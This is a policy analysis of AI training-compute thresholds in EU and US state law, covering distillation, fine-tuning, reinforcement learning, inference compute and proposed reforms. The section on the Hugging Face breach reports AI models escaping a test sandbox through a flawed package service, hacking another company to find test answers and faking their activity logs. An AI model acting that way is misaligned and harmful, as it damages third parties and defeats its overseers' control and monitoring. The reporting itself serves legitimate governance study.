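The table shows the student's total under three possible rules. The last column assumes that the same student had a much larger teacher, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

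| What counts | Student of R1 (FLOP) | Student of a larger teacher (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training, including its base model | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| The same plus generating the samples (EU, if they are private) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| The same plus the teacher's training | About 7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |

The EU's rule on synthetic data makes almost no difference here, but it matters more when synthetic data make up most of a student's pretraining data. If a teacher with 70 billion parameters generated 5 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion, generating the data would take 7 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them would take 2.4 × 10^23. In general, generation takes more compute than training if the teacher has over three times as many parameters as the student and training uses each token once.

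Counting the teacher's training compute would bring the total closer to the compute used to produce the student's capabilities. The R1 student would still be below every threshold, but the student of the larger teacher would exceed all of them. However, a developer that fine-tuned a small model on just 1,000 of the larger teacher's answers would also have to add 2 × 10^26 FLOP, however little the student had learned. Hundreds of harmless models could be classified as frontier models as a result.

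It is also hard to tell which models have a teacher. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. The European Commission's exemption for public synthetic data avoids this problem, but it also exempts developers that deliberately train on a published collection of a frontier model's answers.

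### New York's distillation clause

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

That minimum would have excluded student models that were cheap to train. DeepSeek estimated that creating its 800,000 samples cost $10,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At the same price and 40 per cent utilisation, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would have cost around $3,500. Including the base model's pretraining would have brought the total to only about $4.9 million. A similar student of a true frontier model could therefore have fallen outside the law's scope.

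The Act's duties also applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's model would probably not have spent that much, so the clause would mainly have covered the smaller versions that large developers make of their own leading models.

The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause before it could take effect, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. A distilled model is now a frontier model in New York only if its own total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission could still designate a distilled model below the EU threshold because of its capabilities.

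### Teachers and students in different countries

All of these rules are harder to apply when one company secretly distils another's model from abroad. US developers repeatedly accused Chinese companies of this in 2026. In February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek's uses of Claude included grading answers for reinforcement learning.

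OpenAI made a similar allegation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around access restrictions to collect outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Later allegations involved many more exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* cites a September report in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Also in September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of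 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper. In July, after Washington threatened sanctions, Beijing had accused US companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that none of the three accused Chinese labs had publicly answered the February allegations when it was published.

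Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate and common technique. The dispute is over unauthorised access and how much it has contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it competes with these companies and uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips. Its figures count exchanges with Claude, not improvements in the Chinese models, and EconoTimes points out that they do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector.

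Even the largest alleged distillation campaign would add little to a student model's compute total. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters per token and each exchange involved 5,000 tokens (both guesses), generating the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would have taken about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.5 per cent of the EU's threshold. Exchanges ten times as long would bring the figure to 15 per cent.

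A company that offered such a student in the EU would have to count this compute, unless the answers were publicly accessible. But it could not calculate the amount accurately without knowing Claude's size, which Anthropic does not publish. It would also have to admit how it obtained the data. If the law also counted the teacher's training compute, the student's total would depend mostly on a figure that only Anthropic knows.

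A clause like New York's would require proof that a particular teacher had helped train a particular student. Anthropic based its February attributions on evidence such as IP addresses, account data and, in MiniMax's case, the timing of product releases. Such evidence may show who sent the questions, but a regulator would need the student's training records to learn what the company did with the answers, and those records may be in a country that disputes the accusation. Ansari says regulators have no independent technical means of detecting some ways around a threshold, including distillation.

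The developer of a teacher model can make distillation harder. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had, in early results, cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. Such safeguards don't affect answers a company has already collected, or teacher models whose parameters anyone can download.

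## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference compute

After pretraining, a developer can also make a model more capable without a teacher model, by fine-tuning it, training it with reinforcement learning, connecting it to tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. EU and US state rules count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training compute, but until recently these stages added little to the total. Longer reasoning adds nothing to the total because it happens after training.

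### Fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the methods available at the time and expressed their benefits in a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. If fine-tuning makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as good at a task as one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without fine-tuning, the gain is 5. Most of the methods had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

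| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
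| Running the model as an agent (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and choosing the best with a second model | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |

The agent in the table is an example of scaffolding, a program that organises a model's work, for instance by assigning parts of a task to several copies of the model. Scaffolding and prompting don't change the model's parameters, so they use no training compute.

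Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then fine-tunes it to use tools, with the same relative cost and benefit as Toolformer. The model's total training compute rises to 5.005 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold, but it performs about as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on the tests where tools help.

Fine-tuning can improve a model on one task as much as a large increase in training compute would, without matching that increase on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 into OpenAI's InstructGPT improved its ability to follow instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but brought no gain on many language benchmarks. They took their results from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. These gains came from models older than GPT-4, and developers now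 build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so the estimates cannot simply be applied to current models.

The low cost of fine-tuning matters to regulators because many more companies can afford it than can afford pretraining. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, because someone may improve it after release.

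### Reinforcement learning on the same base model

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss to set common limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in his December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss, their base models are therefore about equally good, and any large difference in capability must come from later training or from how the models are run.

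The comparison uses Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models show a smaller gain, from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while their loss hardly changed. The scores are from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, and the losses are from 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

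GPT-4.5 shows how ranking models by training compute can misjudge their capability. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 points below o3. Unless o3's reinforcement learning took an enormous amount of compute, a law based on total training compute would rank GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

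Part of the 22-point difference comes from inference compute rather than training, because o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not. OpenAI also keeps secret which base model each reasoning model came from, so the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* offers only a best guess.

The whole industry shows a similar change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as they had before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though other improvements happened in the same period.

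### How large reinforcement learning has become

Developers seldom publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the known figures have risen steeply. The training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.788 million used for V3. Its share of computing operations was probably lower, because chips perform fewer operations per hour when generating text.

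Ord thinks the first reasoning models needed only about 1 per cent more compute than their base models. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was by then using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

The highest published figure comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning used 85 per cent of the total compute for its Composer 2.5 model, released in May 2026, or 5.7 times as much as the rest. Composer is a specialised programming model, so the ratio may be lower for a general model.

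This growth changes how well a threshold captures reinforcement learning. Take a base model that needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 10% | 6.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1,000% | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first two steps up from the base model barely change total training compute. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total noticeably, because it multiplies the developer's entire training cost. Ord estimates that developers increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. They could not repeat that increase at a similar cost. The problem of large gains from training that barely changes the total may therefore have been worst in 2024 and 2025, at least for companies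 that train their own models.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model has to comply as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

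The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. With a fixed limit, a company could become a provider simply by choosing a large model to fine-tune.

The modifying company may not know the original figure. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

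- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

Llama 3.1 405B is an example where the original figure is public. A third of its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25. If a company fine-tuned it on 10 billion tokens, the architecture-based formula would give:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

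That is 0.06 per cent of the original compute, so Meta would remain the only provider. To exceed one-third of the original compute, the company would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would take around 9 million H100-hours, or $18 million at $2 an hour. If Meta had not disclosed its training compute and the company could not estimate it, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 trillion tokens.

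The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, one-third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a company that did not know the original figure would have a limit about 90 times lower. Whether a modest fine-tuning run made the company a provider would then depend on whether the original developer had disclosed its training compute.

A company that crosses the limit by modifying an ordinary model takes on limited duties. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the new provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the guidelines presume that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission, assess the risks and protect the model.

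The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and the guidelines call the rule primarily forward-looking. The model Composer 2.5 may be an early example. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* confirms that the company built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the 85 per cent figure for Cursor's share of total compute is right and the rest is Kimi's training, Cursor used about 17 times the one-third limit.

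The combined total would also exceed 10^25 FLOP if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Cursor would then appear to be the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk in the EU, because the guidelines count the compute used to train any parameters a provider builds on. The total would exceed California's threshold only if Kimi K2.5 had taken more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

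The US state laws have no one-third rule. They add later modifications to the original training run and compare the sum with 10^26. The two approaches can disagree in either direction:

| Original model and modification (FLOP) | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25, then 1.5 × 10^25 by another company | The modifier becomes a provider, with systemic-risk duties | Total of 5.3 × 10^25, so the model is not covered |
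| 9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^25 by another company | The modifier does not become a provider | Total of 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company seems to be a frontier developer |
| 9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^25 by the same company | One model, whose provider has systemic-risk duties | Total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the model and the company are covered |
| 8 × 10^24, then 2.5 × 10^24 by another company | The modifier does not become a provider, although the total is 1.05 × 10^25 | Total far below the threshold |

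The last row shows a gap in the EU's approach. The modification takes the model above 10^25 FLOP but uses only 31 per cent of the original compute, so neither company is clearly responsible for the new total. A chain of modifications could widen the gap. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the compute of the model they received, the total would more than double without any of them reaching the one-third threshold. That threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat one of them as a provider if the model had changed significantly.

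For original models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. The compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning therefore might not count towards the one-third threshold.

### Why inference compute does not count

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined how compute rules treat inference. The EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and an emerging, non-statutory UK code all tie duties to training compute and do not address inference. The US state laws also tie duties to training compute, which excludes inference because answering a question does not modify the model.

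The EU's definition covers only activities intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", so the same operation may or may not count, depending on its purpose. If a model uses 10^15 FLOP to solve a mathematics problem and the developer trains it on the solution, that compute counts unless the solution is public. It would not count if the model were solving the problem for a customer.

There are practical reasons for separating training compute from inference compute. A training run ends, and the developer can plan its total compute in advance, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model and varies with each request. A company that publishes its model's parameters has no record of how much other people run it. Cloud providers could keep records for the models they host, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than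 monitoring training runs does.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4 and predicts a further shift towards inference. It argues that policymakers who leave inference out may underestimate a model's effects. Most inference compute, however, goes to serving many users, which doesn't make a model more capable. Training thresholds are weakened by extra compute spent on a single answer, because this can improve a model's capabilities without adding to its training compute.

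More inference compute can greatly improve performance on difficult problems. Ord reads the charts OpenAI published for o1 as showing that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a school mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so matching the first gain would have taken roughly a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also concludes that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning had taught them to use productively. Reinforcement learning thus added little to the training compute that is counted, but made it worthwhile to use much more compute at inference, which is not counted.

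Developers can therefore substitute inference compute for training compute. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can try repeatedly or reason for longer. Ord cites two estimates of how much extra inference compute makes up for a given reduction in training compute. In one, from board-game programs, 1,000 times as much inference compute makes up for a 100-fold reduction in training compute.

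Suppose the smaller model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and normally gives answers of 1,000 tokens. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a normal answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one that uses 1,000 times as much inference compute takes about 2 × 10^17. The developer saves about 10^26 FLOP on training, so it uses less compute overall until it has produced about 500 million such answers.

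A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that point and do better to train the larger model. Someone who wanted only 10,000 answers would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a tiny amount by comparison. The trade-off is therefore most attractive to people with a few valuable questions, including those who want to cause harm. On some tasks, though, performance stops improving long before the user runs out of compute.

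The Commission can take some of this into account when it examines a particular model. The guidelines strongly advise providers who contest a model's classification to describe the tools the model is likely to use, along with its test results. But the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP sends no such description unless the Commission asks for it.

### Whether strong models still need large training runs

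*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that a shift from pretraining to inference could undermine regulation based on training compute thresholds. If developers improve their models mainly by using more compute at inference, the most capable systems may not be those trained with the most compute. Regulators could also no longer assign a model a single level of capability, because its capability would depend on how much each user was willing to spend. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly warns that new AI laws assume that progress will come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies are turning to other methods.

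Defenders of thresholds can reply that these methods work best on a strong base model, which someone has to train. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the later techniques in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining. Cursor's experience with Composer 2, an earlier model on the same base, supports him. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's pretraining loss also improved its results after reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues had also found that many enhancements became effective only once models were large enough.

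Pretraining has not stalled, contrary to what Ord believed in 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better data and methods may explain part of this, so training runs did not necessarily grow at the same rate. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

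The reply does not settle where a threshold should be, because a strong base model may take less compute to train than legislators assumed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less.

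The company that produces the final capabilities also doesn't have to train the base model. Cursor started from parameters that Moonshot had published, and anyone else can do the same. Regulators can use a threshold to identify the original developer when it carries out the large training run, but once the parameters are public, later users can add tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning without adding to any compute total that a regulator sees.

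## Which models the thresholds caught and missed, and proposed changes

Epoch AI estimated that more than 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26. Two events in 2026 cast doubt on whether either threshold covers the right models. OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report it. Anthropic later disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

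### How many models exceed each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the 10^26 threshold (90 per cent intervals). About 30 models were above 10^25 in mid-2025, so that number would have to double roughly every one to two years to reach the forecast range.

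The date when models first exceeded 10^26 FLOP is less certain. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts placed only a few models above that threshold. Grok-3 was one of the clearer cases, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

There is no reliable public count of models above the thresholds for late 2026, because leading developers keep their compute totals secret and outside estimates can be wrong by enough to move a model across a threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. If other developers have also used smaller training runs, the number of models above 10^26 could fall short of the forecast even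 as capable models become more common.

The number of models also depends on what is treated as one model. The European Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, whereas public databases usually list each release separately. Thirty database entries could therefore be fewer than 30 models under EU rules.

### How well compute predicts capability and risk

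Mertens and colleagues found that compute predicts test scores well among the leading models but poorly across the whole field. They also found a fortyfold difference in efficiency within one company. With a difference that large, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though the smaller figure is below every threshold in force for the heavier duties.

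Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She argued that legislators had overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that thresholds as governments had designed them would probably fail to reduce risk.

Heim and Koessler also considered compute a crude proxy, but they thought it good enough for a first filter. Whether that answers Hooker's criticism depends on which mistakes the filter makes. A later evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but someone needs the power to add a dangerous model individually if the filter misses it. The Commission has this power and California does not.

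Risk can also change while training compute stays the same. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). This meant fewer people could misuse the model. OpenAI instead loosened restrictions in its own tests that summer, switching off safety filters to see how well its models could hack.

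### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the environment's only connection to the internet was through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test.

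The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet in late May. After another alert on 27 June, staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

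At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, California's AI law. Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Both statements are about the kind of incident, not the compute used to train the models.

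The text that the California Legislature passed recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

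Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth is closer to applying, because the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED says the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. But as written, the exclusion covers deception during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state could perhaps have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

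The compute threshold may have been a separate obstacle, because all four categories apply only to frontier models. If OpenAI's models were trained with 10^26 FLOP or less, the law would not cover them, regardless of the damage they did. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. But he said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, and OpenAI doesn't routinely publish its own. On the state's reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach however far its models exceeded the threshold.

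State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, plus a cost test, so he can be right only if the models or their base models exceeded that threshold.

Legislators removed two provisions from SB 53 that might have helped address a problem with the compute threshold. A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis notes that they narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

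The recommendations that the Governor of California announced on 18 November 2026 would expand incident reporting, which addresses the reason the state gave. They would also have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, including those whose models had not crossed 10^26. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

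OpenAI said the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that was not. Constantin reports that the EU's reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. The reason is probably that this model was unreleased, since the AI Act places its duties on providers that put a model on the market.

The Act might still apply if OpenAI had built both on the same pretraining run, because the Commission would then treat them as one model. OpenAI doesn't usually disclose whether its models share a pretraining run. A lower compute threshold wouldn't help with this problem, which affects any model that a company uses only internally.

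### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He said most of the year's models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on them.

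He did not give a total for any model or explain how Anthropic had counted. According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, the later stages that California's law names. It is still unclear how synthetic data was treated and whether some models learned from a larger one. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may be partly distilled from the base model behind Mythos. If he is right, the total for Opus 4.8 would omit most of the compute that produced its capabilities.

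Nesov points out that because the statement says "most," Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. An outside guess for Mythos Preview was 10^27.

If the statement is accurate, SB 53 does not require a transparency report for most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, so its general duties under the law would continue. In the EU, any of these models that used more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk. We don't know how many did, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24.

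Anthropic benefits from appearing efficient, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, and he used them to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

BackslashN called the disclosure bad news for treaty proposals that would ban or monitor large training runs, because a secret project would need less hardware than their designers had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods save about two-thirds of the compute, so a model of that level would still need about 10^26 FLOP.

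A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Satellite detection of data centres becomes unreliable at roughly a third of that size, so a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would need only about 6,500 chips, could be hard to spot.

### The proposals side by side

Most of the proposed changes keep compute but move the threshold or add a second test. Others would replace it. The table applies the four tests for a metric that has to work in several countries:

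| Proposal | Same definition everywhere | Same measurement | Outside verification | Stable relation to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP for large developers | Only if the states adopt detailed counting rules like the EU's | The EU allows a 30 per cent margin; the states have no rule | As difficult as it is now | Offsets between 7 and 37 months of algorithmic progress |
| A fixed fraction of the largest training run | Requires agreement on which run is the largest | As for other compute thresholds | Depends on competitors' secret totals | Follows the frontier and releases older models |
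| Company revenue or spending | Fairly easy for revenue, harder for the cost of one model | Accounting rules help | Auditors already check company totals | Indirect; misses small companies with capable models |
| Capability tests | Requires shared tests and pass marks | Varies with tools, prompts and inference compute | Possible with access to the model | The closest link, but tests go out of date |
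| Pretraining loss | Requires a shared text and unit | Precise once those are fixed | Cheap with access to the base model | Reflects better pretraining but not later stages |

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run would rise as that run grew, which would keep the number of newly regulated models steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But if one company did an unusually large run, the threshold would jump, and its competitors' models could fall below it even though they were as dangerous as before.

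### A threshold of 10^25 for large developers

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Developers of much weaker systems would have to follow rules meant for the most advanced ones. Large companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily,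 so the rules could protect them from smaller competitors.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not the 100 times Sacks gave. His figure may still be right for the very largest models.

His concern about small companies would be justified if compute were the only test. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, which SB 53 defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the legislature applied the 10^25 threshold only to those developers, smaller start-ups would be exempt from the new duties. If it instead replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in the definition of a frontier model,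 a start-up that trained such a model would take on the basic duties, such as reporting incidents. Any start-up that offers such a model in the EU already faces a 10^25 threshold with no revenue test.

How much a rule costs also depends on what it requires. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to monitoring and security during model development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An expert quoted in the article worried that competitors might be unable to afford the same measures. Publishing a safety framework, as SB 53 already requires, costs far less, so a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers much more if it triggered OpenAI's proposed duties than if it triggered the law's present ones.

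A shared threshold would not by itself make the EU and California rules equivalent, because the two may count compute differently. These differences rarely matter in both places now, since a model just above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is far above the EU's 10^25. With a shared threshold of 10^25, a model could be close to the threshold in both places, and the differences would matter. For example, a model that used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data would exceed the EU's threshold, but it is unclear under California's law whether the compute for synthetic data counts.

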